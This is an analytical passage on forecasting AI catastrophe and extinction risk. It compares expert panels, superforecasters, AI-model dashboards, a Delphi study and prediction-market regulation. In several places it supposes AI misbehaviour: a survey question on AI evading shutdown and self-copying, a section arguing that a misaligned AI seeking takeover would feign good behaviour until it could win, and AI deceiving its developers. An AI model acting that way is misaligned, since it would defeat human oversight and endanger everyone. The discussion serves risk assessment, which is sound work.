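The two answers are consistent. Together they imply that if AI causes some event above the lower threshold by 2050, there is about a 3% chance that it also causes a catastrophe. Manifold's series on deaths before 2040 implied about a 9% chance of a billion deaths given at least 100. If one ignores the $100 billion alternative, the experts' answers imply that the probability falls to about 62% of its previous value with each tenfold increase in deaths, a somewhat steeper decline than the traders' 71%.

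The severity of the event also affects which group appears most worried. In 2022, superforecasters gave extinction a lower probability than either experts or the public did, but in 2026 they gave the smaller disaster the highest probability of the three groups. They evidently expect accidents because AI is being so widely adopted, but doubt that those accidents will kill a tenth of humanity.

Experts and superforecasters thought that if the smaller event happened by 2050, it had a 50% chance of happening by 2035 and a 25% chance of happening by 2031. For the median expert, that implies probabilities of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Manifold traders gave a 71% chance that an incident would kill 100 people or do $1 billion of damage by the end of 2030. The panel's threshold is lower for deaths but 100 times higher for damage, so the gap might arise because traders mainly expect incidents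 that do between $1 billion and $100 billion of damage but kill few people.

The institute also asked for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities assuming something else happens. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
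|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by about 12 before 2030. The median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

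If progress could only be slow or rapid, an overall figure of 2% by 2050 would mean that experts give rapid progress about a one-in-four chance, because giving the 1% figure for slow progress three times the weight of the 5% figure for rapid progress produces an average of 2%. This is a rough estimate, since progress can also fall between the two and medians don't combine exactly.

An earlier attempt to ask the panel directly went wrong. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute had asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress, then presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Being sure that 40% of panellists will choose "rapid" is different from thinking that rapid progress has a 40% chance. The institute corrected its wording and maintained that the main findings stood.

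### Four AI models and a dashboard

People tire of answering dozens of questions about disasters, so the Forecasting Research Institute now asks AI models as well. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, on 11 September. The dashboard uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, and includes at most one model from each family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week, chooses what to read, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The dashboard shows the median, which for four models is the average of the middle two.

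| Global catastrophe caused by AI | Four AI models, September 2026 | Median expert, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Both the models and the experts put the probability of a catastrophe in the next few years very low. For later years the models give higher probabilities than the experts do. The models' forecasts for different dates imply that the risk is highest between 2031 and 2050, at nearly 0.3% a year.

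The 6% for 2050 is the median of four forecasts that range from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The middle two average 6% and neither exceeds 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three models therefore roughly agreed, and Opus 5 was much lower. If a new model that agreed with Opus 5 replaced one of the middle two, the median would fall to between 3% and 4.5%, even if the world had become no safer. The institute picks models by their scores, so the set will change as companies release new ones. Anyone following the dashboard would need to check whether a change in the median came from the news or from a new set of models.

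The institute also asks the models about the total harm from AI incidents, epidemics and cyberattacks, summed across many events. Each threshold can be met through deaths, illness or economic damage. One example is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, so one death counts the same as $2.2 million. Other researchers and question writers have chosen very different ratios, sometimes apparently without intending to put a price on a life.

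| Question | Deaths | Or damage | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2026 | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Manifold's $1 billion market | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Outlook, one of its thresholds | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Delphi study, 2026 | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

An AI-flown airliner crash that killed 60 people would meet only the expert panel's threshold. A cyberattack that caused $150 billion in damage but no deaths would meet every threshold except the Outlook's.

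For conditional forecasts, each model first predicts the highest score on the capabilities index six months ahead. It then forecasts the risk assuming the score reaches a level to which it assigned only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. Under this assumption, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%, a factor of 1.42. The increase is much smaller than the experts' twelvefold difference between slow and rapid progress, but the models assumed only a modest surprise over six months, while the experts compared different scenarios for 2030.

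Policymakers should be careful with that factor. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the institute tested AI models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. A conditional forecast also doesn't isolate causes. Faster progress may go along with a fierce race between companies, and slowing progress without calming the race might not remove the extra risk.

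The models also answer differently when the question has no deadline and they have no web access. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question with a median of 5%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

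The narrow spread probably doesn't mean that the models have better information than the researchers. Their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters 18% of the time, and Kauk thinks they may be repeating an average of what people have written. More expensive models gave higher answers, about 13% for the most expensive against 7% for the cheapest, while extra reasoning time hardly changed the answers. The Outlook's models can also find published estimates, including the institute's own, so their forecasts aren't independent evidence, though they clearly don't just copy the expert median, since their figure for 2050 is three times as high.

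### When 18 risks pass ten per cent

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher probabilities over a much shorter period in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual.

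| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competitive races between developers | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

These are the five risks with the highest average severity. Under a second scenario with "pragmatic" safety measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

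Such figures differ sharply from the expert panel's 0.3% by 2030, but the two studies define "catastrophic" differently. In the Delphi study, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses would qualify, as would several kinds of harm with no numerical threshold. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* gives the full scale, on which a global breakdown of truth and trust, authoritarian lock-in and a total surveillance state all count as catastrophic. The expert panel's definition of a global catastrophe requires about 800 million deaths.

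The money threshold alone may explain a good deal. In the panel's slow scenario, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from $25 billion in 2026 to $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Interpolating the missing years gives about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030, from American reports alone. AI wouldn't be responsible for all of it, but an expert could reach $100 billion by adding up five years of AI-assisted fraud around the world, without imagining anything most people would call a catastrophe. Someone thinking of a single attack might not reach that total. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already did more damage than that each year.

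The answer format probably pushed the numbers up too. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who had no idea and divided the points evenly would give "catastrophic" 20%, which is close to the highest results in the table. To give it a one in 10,000 chance, an expert would have had to assign it a hundredth of a point, and few people fill in forms that precisely.

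Saeri and colleagues also report means, whereas the panel's figures are medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 80%, the median is 1% and the mean is 8.9%. The difference matters in surveys about AI, as the 1,321 researchers in Kauk's comparison had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

Finally, experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. People who study a risk for a living may well know more about it, but they may also have chosen the subject because it frightened them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and say their experts may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters.

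The chances of the 18 risks can't simply be combined, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between developers makes most of the other risks worse. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The study didn't ask for the overall chance, and a consistent panel could have put it anywhere from about 21.5% upwards. The ranking is more useful, because the panel rated every risk on the same scale, though some harms fit that scale better than others.

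### How good the forecasters have been

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, and superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| AI result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
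| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply sceptical about technology. Across all subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, neither group was more accurate than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, but the median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical single forecast.

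The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk, so their track records are not a reason to prefer either the 6% or the 1% estimate of extinction risk. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

Newer forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In October, Todd (2026) scored about 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had underestimated it too, but by less. Todd, who is on the institute's panel, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was bolder than most, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve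 a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, that its AI had found. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters alike had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem in 2026 at 5% that summer.

People who underestimate AI's progress probably underestimate its dangers as well, and the panel's conditional forecasts can be used to correct roughly for this. If the median expert became certain of rapid progress, their forecast of the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 would rise from 2% to 5%. That is a large change for a policymaker, but it is small compared with the gap between 2% and 62% that comes from asking about a smaller disaster. The correction also assumes that the experts are right about how dangerous rapid progress would be, and none of these results can test that. Forecasters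 can also misjudge what AI can do and still be right about its effects. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment so far.

The case for listening to AI forecasters rests largely on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. When *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the test, models did worse than superforecasters. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with its own tool for finding and filtering news. The Outlook uses general-purpose models, which Alexander puts about six months behind the specialised systems.

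Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, and that the institute has had to extrapolate their performance since. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same caveat. But a live contest gave a similar result. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

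Parity on such questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes, partly because ordinary scoring barely penalises errors on rare events. Under a squared-error score, where lower is better, someone who says 6% when the true chance is 2% scores an average of 0.0016 points worse than someone who says 2%. Answering 50% to everything gives a score of 0.25. A forecaster could overestimate every unlikely event by four percentage points and still rank near the top.

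The AI systems also get help that they wouldn't have with extinction. On ForecastBench's market questions, drawn from sites such as Manifold and Polymarket, entrants receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 entrants did worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none reliably did better. Copying a price is a good strategy when traders have money at stake and will soon learn the answer. A model asked about extinction by 2100 can find only Manifold's 14%, Metaculus's 1% or 2%, and the surveys.

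## The search for near-term questions that bear on extinction

A market price on a moderate AI disaster helps someone worried about extinction only if such a disaster would change how likely extinction seems. The Forecasting Research Institute ran two studies of this, asking people to forecast dozens of nearer-term events and estimate how much each would change their forecast for 2100.

### Measuring what an answer is worth

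Suppose someone puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 20%. They also think a certain warning event would happen by 2030 in half of the futures that end in extinction and in a quarter of the others. Out of 1,000 possible futures, the event would happen in 100 of the 200 that end in extinction and in 200 of the 800 that don't.

The event has a 30% chance of happening. If it does, 100 of the 300 futures still possible end in extinction, so the forecast should rise from 20% to 33%. If it doesn't, 100 of the 700 still possible do, so the forecast should fall to 14%. The forecast moves by 8 percentage points on average, but the rise and fall cancel out when weighted by their probabilities, because someone who expects their forecast to be higher in 2030 should already have raised it.

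Both studies used a logarithmic measure, so that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% could count for more than one from 15% to 18%. The uncertainty in a forecast p is

H(p) = −p·ln(p) − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p).

If c is the chance of the event, and p1 and p0 are the forecasts after a "yes" and a "no", the answer removes on average this share of the uncertainty:

share = 1 − [c·H(p1) + (1 − c)·H(p0)] / H(p).

An oracle that revealed whether extinction would happen would score 100%. The warning event above scores about 4.5%, so even a low-scoring event can change a forecast considerably.

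### Eleven people on each side

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration" held in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. Both groups estimated the chance of "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

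Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks, people from opposite sides met in pairs by video, summarised each other's views and looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. The groups and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that forecasters would spend ten minutes each on and four that would take about an hour each.

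The discussion changed few minds. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to new attention to AI from governments and the public.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the concerned group relied on long arguments because anyone predicting a break with history has more to prove than someone who expects more of the same. Another replied that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. That reply would be stronger if the superforecasters had earned their records on similar questions, but most evidence of forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years.

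The table shows how much of the median participant's uncertainty the answers to some of the questions would remove.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
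| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| An AI disaster kills over 10,000 people or does over $10 billion of damage in three days | 0.41% | 0.01% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 0% | 0% |

Each side would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because participants would take such a change as a sign of convincing new evidence. A contract on such a change would therefore forecast the effect of the evidence but not what the evidence was.

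The three-day disaster is the closest of these questions to a large-loss contract, and it scored poorly. Such a disaster would raise the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk to 32%, compared with 22% without one, and the median sceptic's to 0.25%, compared with 0.10%. But the concerned group gave it only a 17% chance and the sceptics 3%, so both expected to learn little from it by 2030. With 11 people in each group, small differences between scores mean little.

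### One point out of twenty

The question about evaluators did most to narrow the disagreement between the two sides. It concerns ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and any similar group. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would reduce the disagreement between the middle-ranked pair of opponents, whom they call Yael and Blake, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

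| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe | 22.9% | 0.20% |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities by 2030 | 31.5% | 15% |
| Catastrophe if they do | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Catastrophe if they don't | 19.4% | 0.196% |

If evaluators find the abilities, the gap grows to about 30 points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake's view hardly changes. If they don't, the gap shrinks to about 19. The study averaged these outcomes using a 22% chance of a "yes", a compromise between Yael's forecast and Blake's.

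Neither Yael nor Blake believes the 22% figure, though. The expected gap doesn't shrink if we use Yael's 31.5%, since Yael can't consistently expect to become less worried, and it shrinks by about 1.8 points if we use Blake's 15%. The one-point result therefore comes entirely from their disagreement about what the evaluators will find.

It would be hard for any question about 2030 to do much better. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. The two groups also expect the danger at different times. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the concerned group giving a 40% chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI and the sceptics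 30%. A sceptic who expects the danger in 2450 would learn very little from four uneventful years.

A combination of surprises might still change more minds than any one of them, but the organisers didn't ask about combinations. Participants may also have misjudged how they would react. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet some lowered their forecasts substantially during the project because of policy attention, one from 60% to 30%.

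*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) later reported the work in a journal. Most of the questions run until 2030, but events appear to have settled the one about whether AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or the Collatz conjecture. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 seems to qualify, although the rules leave the decision to a panel. The concerned group had given this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%, but both had said it would barely matter, with scores of 0.29% and 0%. Asking the same 22 people for new forecasts would show whether they were right about that.

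### Better questions from interviews

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for informative questions more systematically. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, usually for about an hour each. Thirteen of the experts put the chance of extinction by AI above 10%.

Each interviewee described a path of increasingly strong warning signs, typically for 2030, 2050 and 2070. A sign had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier one had appeared. The interviewee then estimated how much each sign's appearance would change the chance of extinction. These events and probabilities form a tree when drawn as a diagram, which gives the method its name. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would earn $1,000.

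The team turned the interviews into 75 precise questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views ranked them too. The team used these results to choose most of a shortlist, which eventually had 13 questions from the interviews. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of those, and 11 concerned experts rated random selections from most of the list. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on Manifold and Metaculus.

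| Question | Source | Average share of superforecasters' uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or other basics, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers try to disable an AI after it seeks power, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
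| Success at "superalignment" | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
| A computer passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten from the sites. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were 11 times as informative, but with so few raters the difference wasn't statistically significant.

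The comparison is somewhat biased towards the questions from the interviews. The superforecasters helped choose the shortlist they later rated, whereas McCaslin and colleagues selected the sites' questions mainly by popularity and left out any directly about extinction by AI. One person with a strong opinion could also raise an average based on eight people, as happened with the question about cutting people off from money or voting. However, the sites' questions scored so low that I doubt these problems explain the whole difference.

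The first round of ratings poorly predicted the experts' later views. The researchers picked one question, about AI making purchases on its own, at random from the bottom half of the first ranking and added it to the next round. The experts then rated it second among the 2030 questions. Other good questions in the bottom half may have been dropped.

The most informative question is whether a large loss will occur and the response to it will fail. Superforecasters thought extinction would be about 23 times as likely if both happened. An ordinary contract on deaths or damage doesn't cover the response.

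### When a disaster is good news

The adversarial collaboration shows how much the response might matter. One of its questions described an AI disaster that killed 10,000 people or did $1 billion of damage within three days, followed within three years by another ten times as large. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. In the hour-long version, the median answer was 17%, below the group's starting point of 25%. The longer version also included clarifications, so extra thought may not be the only reason for the change. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

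The sceptics' figure moved the other way, rising from 0.32% in the quick version to 1.3% in the longer one. They had expected AI to stay under control and society to respond well to early harm, and two escalating disasters would suggest they were wrong about both.

A disaster may show that AI is dangerous, but it may also frighten people into making AI safer. Participants disagreed in the same way on the question about evaluators. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, one concerned participant would lower their forecast from 60% to 3%, while five others would become more worried.

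An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and a moderate disaster would prompt safeguards that halve the later risk of extinction.

| | AI is hard to control | AI is easy to control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a moderate disaster by 2030 | 40% | 10% |
| Later extinction risk without a disaster | 20% | 2% |
| Later extinction risk after a disaster | 10% | 1% |

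In this example, a contract on the disaster should cost 25 cents, and the overall risk of extinction is about 9%. If the disaster happens, people should become 80% sure that AI is hard to control. The extinction risk would then be 16.4% without new safeguards, but the disaster prompts safeguards that halve it to 8.2%. If 2030 passes without the disaster, people should be only 40% sure that AI is hard to control, but the extinction risk is 9.2% because nobody has added safeguards. The disaster therefore makes it more likely that AI is hard to control, yet slightly lowers the risk of extinction. It lowers that risk only if the safeguards remove more than 44% of the risk that would otherwise follow the disaster.

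Now suppose the price rises. There are at least two possible reasons.

| What traders learn | Price of the disaster contract | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 25 cents | 9.0% |
| Companies are using AI in riskier places, which doubles the chance of a disaster in both cases | 50 cents | 6.9% |
| AI is 80% likely to be hard to control | 34 cents | 13.2% |

In the second row, the price doubles but extinction becomes less likely, because a useful warning is more likely to arrive in time. In the third, the price rises much less but extinction becomes much more likely. Someone who saw only the price would be more alarmed by the second row than the third.

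The assumption that safeguards would halve the risk is optimistic. Governments might respond to the disaster with rules that prevent similar accidents but do nothing about an AI system that deliberately deceives its developers. If the safeguards cut the later risk by only 10%, riskier use of AI would still double the price, but the extinction risk would fall only from about 10.6% to 10.2%.

### From a hundred deaths to eight billion

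Another way to use large-loss prices is to extend their pattern to extinction. If deaths follow a power law, and k is the fraction by which each tenfold step multiplies the probability, then

P(at least N deaths) = P(at least 100 deaths) × k^(log10(N/100)).

Going from 100 deaths to the world's population of about 8.2 billion takes 7.9 tenfold steps, so small errors in k compound quickly. In Manifold's series on AI deaths before 2040, k was 77% for the first step and 60% for the second. Starting from the 78% price for 100 deaths, using 77% for every step gives a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2040, while using 60% gives 1.4%. Prices for small disasters alone therefore aren't enough to determine whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

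The pattern might also fail for disasters close to extinction. If the series' average fraction of 71% held for each tenfold increase in deaths, about 90% of disasters that killed at least half of humanity would kill everyone, because a doubling is only about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about both outcomes. Adding the medians gives a rough estimate that extinction accounts for about three-quarters of the concerned group's probability that AI at least halves the population by 2100, but only about 5% of the sceptics'. Many sceptics argued that killing the last people would be very hard, and a power law based on smaller disasters doesn't account for that.

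A misaligned AI might depart from the pattern in the opposite direction. A plague or a war can stop at any size, but an AI trying to take over would have a reason to avoid moderate disasters. If it killed a million people without taking over, humans would try to shut it down, so it might do better to behave well until it could win. Deaths from AI would then come either from accidents of many sizes or from a takeover that killed nearly everyone.

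Suppose that AI accidents have a 60% chance of killing at least 100 people by some date, and that the chance halves with each tenfold increase in the death toll. Accidents alone then give a 0.25% chance of extinction. A separate 10% chance of a takeover that kills everyone without warning would make extinction about 40 times as likely. A contract that pays $1 if at least 100 people die would still cost 60 cents, because traders can collect only if there is no takeover, and in that case the chance of such an accident is still 60%.

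This depends on the AI being patient and competent. Companies release many models, and a weaker one might try to take over too early and fail, killing some people and revealing the danger. A contract limited to failed takeovers, such as Daniel Eth's market on Manifold, would estimate the chance of such a warning better than one that also counts aircraft crashes.

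## Disaster contracts for real money: from the 2003 Pentagon market to Kalshi and Polymarket

Apart from a few private bets, the forecasts of AI disaster described so far involved little or no money. A real-money exchange would give traders a better reason to do research, but it would need a regulator's permission and a public willing to tolerate it. The US Defense Department struggled to win public acceptance when it tried to open a market on war and instability in 2003.

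### A market on the Middle East

In 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, began funding work on prediction markets. Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* describes the project he helped design. It would cover eight countries, listed by Reason magazine as Egypt, Jordan, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each country and quarter, traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, and US military and financial involvement. Other contracts would cover world trade, US military casualties and Western casualties of terrorism.

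The designers most wanted forecasts of combinations of events. Traders could bet, for example, on how withdrawing US troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there, and how that would affect oil prices. In an early trial, a dozen students made only about a dozen trades over a few days. The team then tested an automated market maker in the laboratory, where six traders set 255 independent prices in five minutes, enough to price every combination of answers to eight yes-or-no questions.

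The team had budgeted $50,000 to subsidise trading, so it limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. It planned to start in September 2003 with 100 testers, each given $100, and to open the market to the public in January 2004.

A sample screen appeared faintly in the background of the project's website, and its example contracts included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a missile attack by North Korea. On 28 July two senators complained that the Pentagon was going to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. The secretary of defense cancelled the whole programme the next morning. According to Hanson, nobody from Congress asked before the cancellation whether the accusation was true or whether the team could drop the offending parts, and DARPA did not defend itself.

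He calls the accusation false, and told a reporter at the time that the aim was to forecast "big, aggregate" events (Nextgov, *DOD's misguided bet on the future*, 2003). But the senators' mistake was easy to make. The team's website showed an assassination contract, the team's plans included a contract on casualties of terrorism, and DARPA had described the programme to Congress that May in terms of predicting a bioweapons attack on Israel. The website also invited visitors to suggest further topics, which Klarreich calls a public relations blunder in *Best Guess* (2003).

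Daniel (2003), a sympathetic reader, complained in *Hayekian markets reconsidered* that nobody seemed to know whether the Pentagon market was open to the public or only to specialists, or whether it would trade "assassination futures" or only indices of political stability. *Reason* reported a plan for 10,000 traders by October at a cost of $8 million. According to Hanson, the programme's manager had requested $8 million for the next few years and never received it.

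Some of the people involved thought secrecy would have saved the project. Nelson, of the university-run Iowa Electronic Markets, wanted a market on terrorist attacks that the public would never hear about, with traders drawn from the CIA, the FBI and perhaps Israeli intelligence, according to Nextgov's *Is there a future for futures trading?* (2004). Hanson's team had considered running markets inside government agencies, but moving money between agencies raised legal problems, and no single agency was keen. A secret market also couldn't give the public an estimate of the risk, which is what people want from a market on AI risk.

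The episode is only moderate evidence about what the public will tolerate. The office that ran the programme was already in trouble over Total Information Awareness, a surveillance project, and the Senate had voted that summer to cut off its funding. A market run by a less hated office might have survived. But the Pentagon cancelled this one within a day over two examples on a sample screen, even though the bets were too small to make anybody rich.

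### What US law forbids

Since 2000, a registered US exchange has been able to list a new contract without prior approval by certifying that the contract complies with the law, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* explains. In 2010, Congress added an exception that lets the CFTC block an event contract involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or anything illegal under federal or state law, if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest.

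In 2011 the CFTC went further and banned all five kinds outright in Rule 40.11. The law firm Cahill notes that the rule didn't define the five kinds or require the public-interest analysis that Congress had asked for, and that nearly every attempt to apply it caused a dispute. On 4 December 2026 the commission replaced the ban with a review of individual contracts. The new rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication.

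In its review, the CFTC first asks whether the event that settles the contract is part of one of the five activities. If it is, the CFTC weighs the contract's usefulness for insurance and information against the risks of manipulation, leaks and unclear settlement. It expects contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war to fail in the "overwhelming majority" of cases, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026).

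The CFTC's proposal of June 2026 gave examples of where the first step draws the line.

| Subject | Event that triggers the review | Event that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Strait of Hormuz | Iran starts an armed conflict there | A certain volume of crude oil passes through |
| Nicolás Maduro | He is out of office by a certain date | He loses an election |
| Crime | Somebody commits a murder | A court convicts Bernard Madoff of fraud |
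| Terrorism | A politically motivated cyberattack cuts off New York's electricity for over a day | The government tightens airport screening |

An assassin could cause the contract on Maduro leaving office to resolve "yes", even though the contract doesn't mention violence. The proposal treats such a contract as involving assassination unless its terms exclude assassination, for instance by counting only electoral defeat, resignation, constitutional removal, a negotiated departure or natural death.

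This reasoning matters for AI because people could use AI to cause many of the disasters that traders would want to bet on. The next table applies the reasoning to some possible contracts. The CFTC has not ruled on any of them, so the right-hand column is an interpretation.

| Possible contract | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| AI contributes to at least 1,000 deaths in a year | The CFTC reviews it and probably blocks it, because a war or terrorist attack could cause the deaths |
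| The same, but excluding war, terrorism, assassination and crime | No public-interest review |
| A militant group uses AI to shut down a power grid | The CFTC reviews it and almost certainly blocks it |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI pass $50 billion in a year | The CFTC reviews it but may allow it, since the proposal is lenient towards contracts on general crime rates |
| A US agency orders a company to withdraw an AI model after a fatal accident | No public-interest review |

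An American exchange could therefore probably list a contract on AI accidents, as long as it excluded deliberate attacks. The price would then reflect only part of the risk from AI. Suppose traders see a 10% chance of a large accident by some date and a 15% chance that terrorists or an army use AI to do as much damage (ignoring the chance that both happen). A lawful contract paying $1 would cost 10 cents and leave out 60% of the risk. It is already difficult to decide whether AI caused a blackout, for example, and whoever settled this contract would also have to decide whether the blackout was an accident or an attack.

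Loss of control is harder to classify. The proposal describes terrorism as coercive violence or destruction with some link to political or social groups, and war as belligerent military activity or violence by organised groups. It is unclear whether an attack on people by an AI system acting on its own initiative would fit either description, or whether an AI system could commit a crime at all.

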